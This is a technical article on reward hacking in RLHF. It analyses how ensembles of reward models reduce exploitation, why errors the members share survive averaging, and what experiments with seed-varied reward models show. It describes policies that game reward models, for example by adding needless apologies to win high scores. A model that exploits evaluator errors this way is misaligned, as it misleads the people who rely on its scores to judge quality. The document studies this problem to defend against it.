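# Shared errors in reward-model ensembles, compared with diversity among training partners

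## Reward models, ensembles and training partners

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer the annotators prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model predicts human judgement imperfectly, training also pushes the language model towards answers that score highly because of the reward model's mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking, overoptimization or exploitation.

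A common remedy is to score each answer with an ensemble of several reward models instead of one. Researchers who train agents for cooperative games face a similar problem. An agent that trains with a single partner learns habits that work only with that partner, and a standard remedy is to train it with a varied population of partners. Both remedies depend on how the members of the group differ, so what game researchers have learned about varied partners may also apply to reward models.

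### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model is trained on comparisons between answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the annotator preferred that answer. Nobody recorded an absolute score for either answer, so the reward model has to infer a score for each from many such choices.

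The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links the scores to the choices. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. Then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring one a chance of about 88%. Developers usually start from a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single score, and train the network to maximize the probability of the annotators' choices under the formula.

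A reward model's predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the predictions, so preference data leave a constant undetermined for each prompt. This is harmless with a single reward model but causes problems with several.

### How a policy uses the score

The language model in training is the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability it gives to each answer. Its usual objective is

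$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score over prompts drawn from a distribution $\rho$. The second subtracts the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from a reference policy, typically the same model before this stage of training. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this movement. Developers often optimize this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update.

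The penalty is used because the reward model is unreliable. Liu and colleagues explain that without it, the policy may move far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. But Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the penalty does not correct the reward model's errors, and that the policy should move away from the reference when the improvement is real.

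Best-of-n optimizes against the reward model without training the policy. The policy draws $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. As with training, the strength of the optimization can be measured by the KL divergence from the original policy, which is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This bound is about 1.8 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) for 16 answers, and about 8.4 for 12,500, the most that Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Stronger optimization quickly requires much more compute, but *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that best-of-n comes close to the theoretical limit on the reward gained for a given KL divergence.

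### What exploitation looks like

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy trained against such a model can raise its score by apologising when no apology is needed, without improving the answer.

An error like this may do little damage while few answers contain apologies. Optimization changes that because it searches for high-scoring answers, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. As the policy changes, its answers also become less like those in the preference data, so the reward model has to score kinds of answers on which it was never corrected. According to Coste and colleagues, the score from a fixed reward model almost always keeps rising during optimization, while true quality improves at first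 and then often falls.

### Combining several reward models

Researchers combine reward models into an ensemble hoping that different models will make different mistakes. The method that takes the least compute is to fine-tune the same pretrained model several times with different random seeds, which changes the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the training data. This is called a finetune ensemble. In a pretrain ensemble, the underlying language models come from separate pretraining runs with different seeds, which takes much more compute.

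Someone then has to turn the members' scores into one number. Four rules are common:

- The mean of the scores.
- The median.
- The minimum, which Coste and colleagues call worst-case optimization.
- The mean minus the standard deviation of the scores, so that disagreement among members costs the policy something. Coste and colleagues use a close relative, the mean minus a weighted variance.

Invented scores from five members show how the rules can part company.

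| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.2, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Poor, but one member overrates it | 0.2, 0.1, 0.0, −0.1, 5.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

The mean selects the poor answer, and the other three rules select the sound one. Coste and colleagues note more generally that the mean is not a cautious rule, because one member's large overestimate can raise it too much. The minimum protects the policy as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer. However, one member that underrates a good answer can cause it to be rejected, and Coste and colleagues accept that such a conservative rule can reduce performance.

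The undetermined constant matters here. If one member adds ten points to every answer on a given prompt and another subtracts ten, the minimum is always the second member's score, and the other members have no effect. The median has a similar problem, but the mean does not, because the constants shift every answer to the prompt equally. Eisenstein and colleagues address this during reward-model training by adding a small term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero.

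No rule on the list helps when all five members overrate the same answer. The mean, median and minimum of five inflated scores are all inflated, and if the members agree closely, there is little spread to subtract. The choice of members therefore probably matters more than the choice of rule, and Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between rules in their experiments.

### Partners and private conventions

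In cooperative games, the corresponding research problem is zero-shot coordination, in which an agent must cooperate with a partner it has never met, without time to adapt. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the problem, and *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Lupu, Hu and Foerster, 2021) summarises its rules. The players agree on a training method before they know the task. Each then trains alone, and afterwards they play together with their policies fixed.

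The obvious training method is self-play, in which one learning process controls both players and maximises $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, the pair's expected return. Pairing agents from separate training runs gives the cross-play score. Hu and colleagues illustrate the gap between the two scores with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine and scores the full point, but nothing distinguishes that lever from the other eight, so a separately trained agent will most likely have settled on a different one. Two strangers who pick at random among the nine can expect 0.11 points. They would do better to pull the 0.9 lever, but self-play never learns to choose it.

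The same thing happens on a larger scale in the card game Hanabi. Players see everyone's cards except their own and must lay cards down in order, using a limited supply of hints about colour or rank. Agents that Hu and colleagues trained by self-play averaged 23.97 out of 25 when paired with themselves, and 2.52 when paired with agents from other runs of the same method. One cause of the drop was that agents from different runs interpreted hints about the fifth colour differently. Either interpretation works if both players share it, but the agent giving the hint meant "discard your first card", and its new partner took it as an instruction to play the second.

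Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of a game during training (in Hanabi, the card colours), so that agents cannot rely on arbitrary labels. It raised the cross-play average to 15.32. Twenty members of a board game club also scored higher with a bot trained by a version of this method, averaging 15.75 points against 9.15 with a leading self-play bot. But other-play requires knowing a game's symmetries in advance, and *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) shows that agents can still learn incompatible solutions when several solutions maximise its objective equally well.

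Population training goes about it differently. Given partners $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$, one trains a single agent to do well with all of them, the common best response:

$$\mathrm{BR} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi, \pi_i).$$

When an agent trains with several partners, a habit that only one of them can follow earns little reward. This helps only if the partners have different habits. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) lists Fictitious Co-Play, a method that trains several pairs from different seeds and keeps copies from the start, middle and end of training, so that the learner plays with unskilled partners as well as skilled ones. Lupu and colleagues add a reward for differences among the partners. Adding partners may not be enough by itself, since cross-play scores stayed low when Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents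 on Hanabi.

### The reward model in the partner's place

A policy trained against a reward model is much like an agent trained with one partner. In both cases, something outside the policy responds to what it does, the response determines its return, and training makes the policy a best response to that particular responder. With an ensemble, the objectives are also similar. Under the mean rule, the policy maximises $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \mathbb{E}[r_i(x,y)]$ minus the KL penalty, where $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the ensemble members. Replacing the expected score from member $i$ with $J(\pi, \pi_i)$ turns the first term into the objective of the common best response.

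| Training a language model | Training for a cooperative game |
|---|---|
| Reward model | Partner |
| Policy | Agent that learns a best response |
| Ensemble | Partner population |
| Score from the reward model used in training | Return with the training partner |
| Score from a separate evaluator, or from people | Return with a new partner, or with people |
| Exploited error | Private convention |

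Research on communication games had already drawn part of this comparison. In these games, a speaker describes one of several images and a listener must identify it. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, call the listener a "learned reward module" because the speaker's reward depends on whether the listener chooses correctly. They trained the speaker and listener together. In one test, the speaker's message was "Mike has a hat", which was true of both images. A human could only guess, but the listener chose correctly because the phrase had acquired some further meaning between them. On the harder images, a speaker trained without natural-language data reached 98% with its own listener but only 50%, which is chance, with people. Lazaridou and colleagues describe this as a general fault of self-play, not one limited to language.

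In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) train a speaker with a fixed listener, which they call a "listener reward model". This setup is the closer match to RLHF, where the reward model also usually stays fixed during training. The speaker could use any of some 51,000 word fragments to describe simple coloured shapes. It succeeded 98% of the time with its training listener and 37% with a listener it had not trained with, where guessing gives 33%. With the training listener and new images it still succeeded 94% of the time, so it had overfitted to the listener and hardly at all to the images. Only 1% of its fragments came from the vocabulary of the original captions. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the listener remaining highly confident on messages unlike any it had trained on.

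Their remedy was to average the predictions of an ensemble of up to 30 listeners, each with its own random starting point and share of the data. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar listeners closed as the ensemble grew. Randomly switching off parts of a single listener to simulate a population did not close it. This result is encouraging for ensembles, but it comes from small networks in a toy world. The listeners also began from different random weights, whereas the members of a finetune ensemble begin from the same pretrained model. Changing only the seed has protected policies less well than this result might suggest.

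The comparison between reward models and training partners is an analogy, and neither of the communication studies tested it on reward models fitted to human preferences. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) also describes RLHF as a game, but an adversarial one, with the policy as the reward model's opponent. The errors differ too, since a convention in Hanabi is only arbitrary, whereas a misplaced reward for apologies is wrong however many reward models share it. Game researchers found that a partner population helps when its members differ in the habits an agent might otherwise rely on. The analogy therefore raises the question of how evaluators would have to differ so that a policy could raise their combined score only by giving better answers.

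## Which errors an ensemble can cancel

Averaging several reward models removes some of their errors but not others. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) use variances, correlations and one inequality to work out which errors remain and how much a search for high-scoring answers can gain from them.

### Quality, offset and error

Take an ensemble of $J$ members whose scores are already on a common scale. Member $j$'s score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

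$$r_j(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,y).$$

Here $q$ is the answer's true quality. The offset $b_j(x)$ is the same for every answer to the prompt, like the constant that preference data leave undetermined. The error $e_j$ varies from answer to answer. Since the offset absorbs the member's average error on the prompt, $e_j$ averages zero over the answers that the policy normally produces, but policy training can break this condition.

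Under the mean rule, offsets cannot change which answer wins, but errors can. In the simplest case each error has two independent parts:

$$e_j = c + u_j.$$

The shared error $c$ is the same for every member, while $u_j$ belongs to member $j$ alone. If all five members of an ensemble have learned to reward apologies, the bonus for an apology is part of $c$. If only one has learned it, the bonus is part of that member's $u_j$. The mean score is then

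$$\bar r = q + \bar b + c + \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} u_j.$$

The members' own errors partly cancel, and $c$ passes through in full. The same is true under the other combination rules.

### How many members an ensemble is worth

Let each $e_j$ have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between the errors of two members. The variance of the mean error $\bar e$ adds up $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances:

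$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{J^2}\Big(J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \rho\,\frac{J-1}{J}\right).$$

In the simple split, $\rho\sigma^2$ is the variance of $c$ and $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$ is the variance of each $u_j$. The same quantity therefore equals $\rho\sigma^2 + (1-\rho)\sigma^2/J$, and adding members shrinks only the second term.

Members with independent errors would bring the variance down to $\sigma^2/J$. Asking how many independent members would do as well as the actual ensemble gives the effective number of members:

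$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

When $\rho = 0.5$, the mean error of five members has variance $0.6\sigma^2$, the same as for $5/3$, or about 1.7, independent members. Doubling the ensemble to ten raises this equivalent number to about 1.8. Adding more members can never raise it above $1/\rho$, which is 2.

| Average correlation | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members | 100 members | Ceiling |
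|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If the members' errors in a five-member ensemble have a correlation of 0.5, lowering it to 0.25 reduces the ensemble's error more than adding 95 members does. Correlations can also be negative, down to $-1/(J-1)$ for an ensemble of $J$ members, where the errors cancel completely.

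Survey statisticians already use this formula when they question several people from one household, whose answers tend to be similar. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to ten language-model judges that choose between two answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, the ceiling is a little under 5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a panel of nine judges.

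The ceiling also limits accuracy. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) consider questions with two possible answers, where each model's evidence for the correct one is normally distributed with a positive mean. If the mean and standard deviation are both 1, one model chooses correctly 84% of the time. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 reach 90%, and an unlimited number reach 92%. Five independent models would reach 99%.

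Two ensembles can have the same average correlation but call for different ways of combining their scores. Suppose three of five members give identical scores and the other two err independently. Three of the ten pairs have a correlation of 1 and seven have a correlation of 0, so the average is 0.3 and the effective number is 2.3. A second ensemble of five, in which every pair has a correlation of 0.3, has the same average and effective number. In the first ensemble, a developer can raise the effective number to 3 by giving the identical trio one vote between them. In the second, equal weights are already the best available. The median would be a poor choice for the first ensemble because it always equals the trio's score.

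Hossain and colleagues found in experiments that when a small group of judges shared a weakness, the measured average correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable. The effective number summarizes well how much noise averaging removes, but it does not predict how often a majority will be right.

### Disagreement and the error that remains

Since developers can observe how much the members disagree, disagreement looks like a natural warning sign of exploitation. One measure of it is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean:

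$$D = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(r_j - \bar r)^2, \qquad r_j - \bar r = (b_j - \bar b) + (u_j - \bar u).$$

Both $q$ and $c$ drop out of the subtraction. If the members' offsets are equal, the expected disagreement is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u_j) = \sigma^2(1-\rho)\,\frac{J-1}{J}.$$

Each member's error variance, $\sigma^2$, is the sum of the expected disagreement and the variance of the mean error. For a fixed $\sigma$, then, the more the members are expected to agree, the larger the variance of the mean error. With five members and $\sigma = 1$, independent errors give an expected disagreement of 0.8 and a mean-error variance of 0.2. At $\rho = 0.5$ the figures are 0.4 and 0.6, and at $\rho = 0.9$ they are 0.08 and 0.92.

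A large error that all members share therefore doesn't increase a penalty on disagreement. Offsets, however, can increase it. If one member adds the same amount to its score for every answer to a prompt, it creates disagreement on that prompt, even though the offset can't affect which answer wins.

According to Afrin and Shihab, disagreement among ensemble members can still point to ambiguous prompts, badly calibrated members and examples on which more human labels would probably change the scores, but it cannot be used to rank answers by an error that every member makes.

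### Why the scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, neither disagreement nor any other statistic can find the shared error.

Take any function $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the policy's answers to a prompt. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

$$q' = q + h, \qquad e_j' = e_j - h.$$

Each member's score is then

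$$q' + b_j + e_j' = q + h + b_j + e_j - h = r_j.$$

Every score is the same as before, and so is anything computed from the scores. But the mean error has changed from $\bar e$ to $\bar e - h$, where $h$ could have been almost anything.

Suppose all five members score an answer one point higher when it contains an apology. That point is entirely shared error if people don't care about apologies, and correct if they value an apology at exactly one point. The scores are identical either way. More members, more prompts or a better statistical method won't distinguish the two cases, since the proof holds for any number of members and any amount of data.

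An assumption about the form that quality and shared error take can make it possible to tell the two apart, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption. A measure of quality from outside the ensemble can also separate them.

### How far a search can overrate its winner

The variance of the mean describes the error on a typical answer, but exploitation concerns the highest-scoring answer, and searching for high scores favours answers with large positive errors. Suppose the user gets whichever of $K$ answers has the highest mean score, which is best-of-n with $K$ in place of $n$.

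Write $z_k$ for the mean error on answer $k$. Afrin and Shihab assume that the errors are sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. Formally, there is a number $v$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda z_k}] \le e^{\lambda^2 v/2} \quad \text{for every } \lambda.$$

For normally distributed errors, $v$ is simply $\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$. Then for any positive $\lambda$,

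$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max_k z_k]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \max_k z_k}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_k}\big] \;\le\; K e^{\lambda^2 v/2}.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the exponential function is convex. The middle one holds because the largest of several positive numbers is no greater than their sum, and the last one is the assumption. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

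$$\mathbb{E}[\max_k z_k] \le \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. The winner's error cannot exceed the largest error among the $K$ answers, so the expected amount by which the ensemble overrates the winner, apart from the offset common to all answers, is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. This bound holds even if the $K$ errors are not independent.

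The table below gives the bound for $K = 64$ and normal errors. Its last column gives the number of answers at which each ensemble's bound reaches that of a single member at 64 answers.

| Ensemble | Variance of mean error | Bound at 64 answers | Answers needed to reach a bound of 2.9σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | σ² | 2.9σ | 64 |
| Five members, ρ = 0.5 | 0.6σ² | 2.2σ | 1,024 |
| Unlimited members, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5σ² | 2.0σ | 4,096 |
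| Five independent members | 0.2σ² | 1.3σ | about 1 billion |

The number of answers in the last column is 64 raised to the power of the effective number of members. For five members with a correlation of 0.5, a search 16 times as large eliminates the whole advantage over a single evaluator. For five independent members, no practical search of this kind would be large enough to do so.

An overrated answer may still be the best one available. The quality lost through the search is the difference in quality between the best of the $K$ answers and the one selected. The selected answer's mean score is at least as high as the best answer's, so this loss cannot exceed the difference between their errors. Offsets cancel in that difference, and the expected loss is at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$.

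Typical results fall well below both bounds. Afrin and Shihab simulated normal qualities and errors for 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of answers, with 50,000 prompts each. Average overrating was at most 56% of its bound, and average lost quality was at most 12% of its bound. One reason is that quality also helps an answer to win. If quality and mean error are normal with variances 1 and $v$, error accounts for $v/(1+v)$ of the winner's lead over the average answer. With $\sigma = 1$, that share is half for one member, 38% for five members with a correlation of 0.5, and 17% for five independent members.

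### From a search to a trained policy

Best-of-n selects only from answers that the original policy produces. With 64 draws, it can make any answer at most 64 times as likely. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the KL divergence from the original policy is then at most about 3.2 nats. Errors measured on a sample of the policy's ordinary answers are therefore a reasonable guide to the errors that will arise during the search.

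The bound also covers a search that adapts, for instance by proposing new answers similar to earlier high scorers. This requires that, given the search's history so far, the mean error on the next answer still averages zero and is still sub-Gaussian with the same $v$. Policy training can easily violate this condition. If apologies raise the score, training leads the policy to apologise in most of its answers, and the shared error on the next answer is then positive on average. This bias grows with training, and the bound does not limit it because the bound covers only chance fluctuations around zero. Afrin and Shihab therefore make no claim about unrestricted policy training.

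A different bound does extend to trained policies. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) limits the gain in reward to a multiple of the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. Applying the same reasoning to the mean error gives a limit of $\sqrt{2v\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which requires errors to be sub-Gaussian only under the reference policy. At a divergence of 50 nats, the limit is 7.7σ for five members with a correlation of 0.5 and 10σ for one member. This is much weaker protection than the 2.2σ limit for a search over 64 answers. The bound also depends on errors so rare under the reference policy that no realistic sample would contain one, so nobody can check the sub-Gaussian assumption directly.

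Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the rarity of extreme errors makes a large difference. They call an error distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can make its average score arbitrarily high by producing hugely overrated answers so rarely that its KL divergence hardly changes.

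Suppose the probability of an error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. A policy that produces answers overrated by at least 1,000 points once in every 1,000 answers gains about one point or more on average, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of roughly 0.013 nats. With normal errors of variance 1, producing answers overrated by at least 10 points once in every 10 answers gives a similar gain, but the divergence is about 5 nats. For the same average gain, raising the threshold further reduces the divergence required if errors are heavy-tailed and increases it if they are normal. If the shared error is heavy-tailed, adding members to the ensemble doesn't help, because the ensemble mean contains that error in full.

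The evidence on real reward models is limited but fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found them consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence for a gain of about 0.02 points. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. In their more optimistic theorem, true quality can rise without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed. That result requires errors that are both light-tailed and independent of quality, and they think real errors probably aren't independent.

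### Measuring quality from outside

The members' scores alone are not enough to detect shared error, so detecting it requires a separate measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. For a maths problem, the anchor can be a program that checks the final answer. Subtracting an exact anchor from each member's score leaves only the offset and the error, and the covariances between the members' errors then show how much error they share.

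Most anchors are themselves noisy. Let the anchor be $\tilde q = q + \eta$, where the noise $\eta$ has variance $\tau^2$ and is independent of the members' errors. The estimated error of member $j$ becomes

$$\tilde e_j = r_j - b_j - \tilde q = e_j - \eta.$$

The anchor's noise adds the same $-\eta$ to every member's measured error, which raises every variance and covariance by $\tau^2$. The noise looks exactly like an error that all the members share, and it leaves their disagreement unchanged. In a simulation with four members and a correlation of 0.5, the true variance of the mean error was 0.625, but it appeared to be 1.626 when measured against an anchor with a noise variance of 1. The apparent correlation would be 0.75, and an ensemble equivalent to 1.6 independent members would seem equivalent to 1.2.

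Hossain and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect with real judges. When they randomly flipped between 1% and 10% of the reference labels, the measured error correlation rose from 0.208 to 0.226. Errors in human labels can therefore make judges' errors look somewhat more correlated than they are.

A second anchor removes the problem if its noise is independent of the first anchor's noise and of the members' errors. One measures member $j$ against anchor 1 and member $k$ against anchor 2, and takes the covariance:

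$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_j - \eta_1,\; e_k - \eta_2) = \mathrm{Cov}(e_j, e_k).$$

All terms containing $\eta_1$ or $\eta_2$ vanish. In the simulation, the corrected estimate stayed at about 0.62 at every noise level. Afrin and Shihab advise choosing anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, because two language models may well share errors.

The correction also needs a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab wanted a guaranteed limit on overrating that did not assume normally distributed errors. On grade-school maths problems, they used an exact checker and a separate reward model as anchors, with one pair of answers to each of 80 prompts. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the resulting guarantee was no tighter than the range of the scores. Shrinking the allowance to the size of the estimate would take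 about 100,000 pairs.

More data won't help if the anchors make the same mistakes as the ensemble. Suppose anchor 1 contains a fraction $\lambda_1$ of the shared error $c$, and anchor 2 a fraction $\lambda_2$. Subtracting each anchor from the ensemble leaves $(1-\lambda_1)c$ and $(1-\lambda_2)c$, so the two-anchor method estimates the shared variance as $(1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\mathrm{Var}(c)$. If each anchor contains half of the shared error, the estimate misses three-quarters of its variance. If either anchor contains all of it, the ensemble seems to have no shared error.

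Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tries to estimate these fractions instead of assuming that they are zero. Let $A$ be the covariance between two members' scores, $B$ the covariance between the two anchors, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ the covariances of the members with each anchor. If quality and one shared error account for everything these measures have in common, and every member contains both in equal strength, then

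$$\mathrm{Var}(q) = \frac{AB - M_1M_2}{A + B - M_1 - M_2}.$$

The variance of the shared error is $A - \mathrm{Var}(q)$, from which we can calculate each anchor's share. The formula is undefined when an anchor contains the whole shared error, because the denominator is then zero.

Real panels don't seem to fit this model, which implies that every pair of members has the same covariance. Sunkavalli tested this on three people rating 431 stories and on six language models from different providers judging 499 maths and science answers, and both panels failed. Sunkavalli still applied the formula to the language models, using artificial anchors whose errors had known correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 with the shared error. The estimates were 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, although a correlation cannot exceed 1.

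Even a panel that passed the check could be misleading, because adding a term $h$ to quality and subtracting it from the errors of both the members and the anchors leaves every observed number unchanged. For example, if the reward models and the people or programs that supply the anchors equally favour a confident tone, the formula counts that preference as quality.

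## Reward models that differ only in random seed

How much an ensemble helps depends on how much its members' errors overlap, which only experiments with real reward models can show. In an early experiment from December 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google built pretrain and finetune ensembles, whose members differed only in their random seeds.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

The researchers pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. All used T5, a language-model design from Google. The seed determined a model's starting weights and the sample of web text it trained on. The samples differed because no run completed a full pass through the same text collection.

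The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, with a new seed each time, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. A pretrain ensemble contained one reward model from each of the five pretraining runs, while a finetune ensemble contained all five from a single pretraining run.

There were three tasks:

- TL;DR: summarizing Reddit posts. The reward models learned from people's choices between two summaries.
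- Helpfulness: writing an assistant's next reply in a conversation. Half of a set of 44,000 examples went to the reward models and the other half to the policy.
- XSum/NLI: summarizing news articles without adding anything the article does not support. Here the reward models learned from pairs of texts with labels for whether one follows from the other, so this task has no preference pairs.

The policy was a 770-million-parameter T5 for the two summarization tasks and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 for dialogue. The researchers optimized it with best-of-n, sampling up to 64 answers for TL;DR and 32 for Helpfulness. They also used reinforcement learning, training a separate policy for each value of the KL penalty $\lambda$.

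Two automatic evaluators judged the results in place of human raters. The first was a reward model built on the largest T5 and fine-tuned on the same data as the ensemble members. It matched the annotators' choices on 79.5% of held-out TL;DR pairs, compared with 71.4% for the average 3-billion-parameter member. On Helpfulness the difference was smaller, 71.5% compared with 69.2%. Because this evaluator learned from the same comparisons as the members, it may have learned some of the same mistakes.

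The second evaluator was a large PaLM 2 model that had never trained on those comparisons. The researchers showed it each pair of answers in both orders, collected eight verdicts per order on which answer was better, and used the majority verdict. This took so much compute that they did it only for the largest reward models.

### The same accuracy, different choices

The 25 reward models for a task had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. The standard deviation was 0.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter models on TL;DR, and at most 1.2 points for any task or size, so accuracy would have given a developer very little basis for choosing among them.

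The reward models disagreed when they were used to select summaries. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 TL;DR summaries, it scored its picks 2.88 on average, compared with 0.67 for an unselected summary. Other reward models from the same pretraining run scored those picks 2.63, and reward models from other pretraining runs scored them 2.35.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it yields models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but behave differently on other data. The preference pairs do not determine how a reward model should score the unusual answers that optimization produces, so those scores depend partly on the seed.

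The three scores allow a rough split of the selector's error. Suppose the error on an answer has three independent parts,

$$e = c + p + f,$$

where $c$ is common to all 25 models, $p$ is common to the five models from one pretraining run, and $f$ belongs to a single fine-tuned model. The selector's score for its own pick contains all three. Models from the same run share $c$ and $p$ with the selector. Their own $f$ averages zero, because they had no part in choosing the answer. Models from other runs share only $c$. The two gaps then estimate how much $f$ and $p$ inflated the winner's score:

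$$f:\; 2.88 - 2.63 = 0.25, \qquad p:\; 2.63 - 2.35 = 0.28.$$

A finetune ensemble can average away only the first of these amounts, while a pretrain ensemble can reduce both. Neither can reduce $c$, and the comparison gives no estimate of it because all three scores include it. Even 2.35 may therefore be too high.

The part due to pretraining did not disappear in larger models. It was 0.21 at 220 million parameters, 0.40 at 770 million and 0.28 at 3 billion. The part due to fine-tuning rose from 0.08 to 0.16 to 0.25 across the same sizes, so changing the fine-tuning seed had a larger effect in the largest models than in the smallest.

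The reward models also usually chose different summaries. Given 64 summaries, two 3-billion-parameter reward models from different pretraining runs picked the same one 26% of the time, and two from the same run did so 43% of the time, compared with under 2% by chance.

The reward models disagreed even more as reinforcement learning went on. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers drew five summaries per post from the TL;DR policy and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell most when the KL penalty was weak and when the two models came from different pretraining runs.

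### What the ensembles gained

Averaging reward models that disagree this much about the winners should help, and it did. The table gives win rates for best-of-n with the mean rule. A win rate is the percentage of prompts on which the first evaluator scored the selected answer above one from the original policy. The TL;DR figures are for 64 answers per prompt and the Helpfulness figures are for 32.

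| Task and size of each reward model | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
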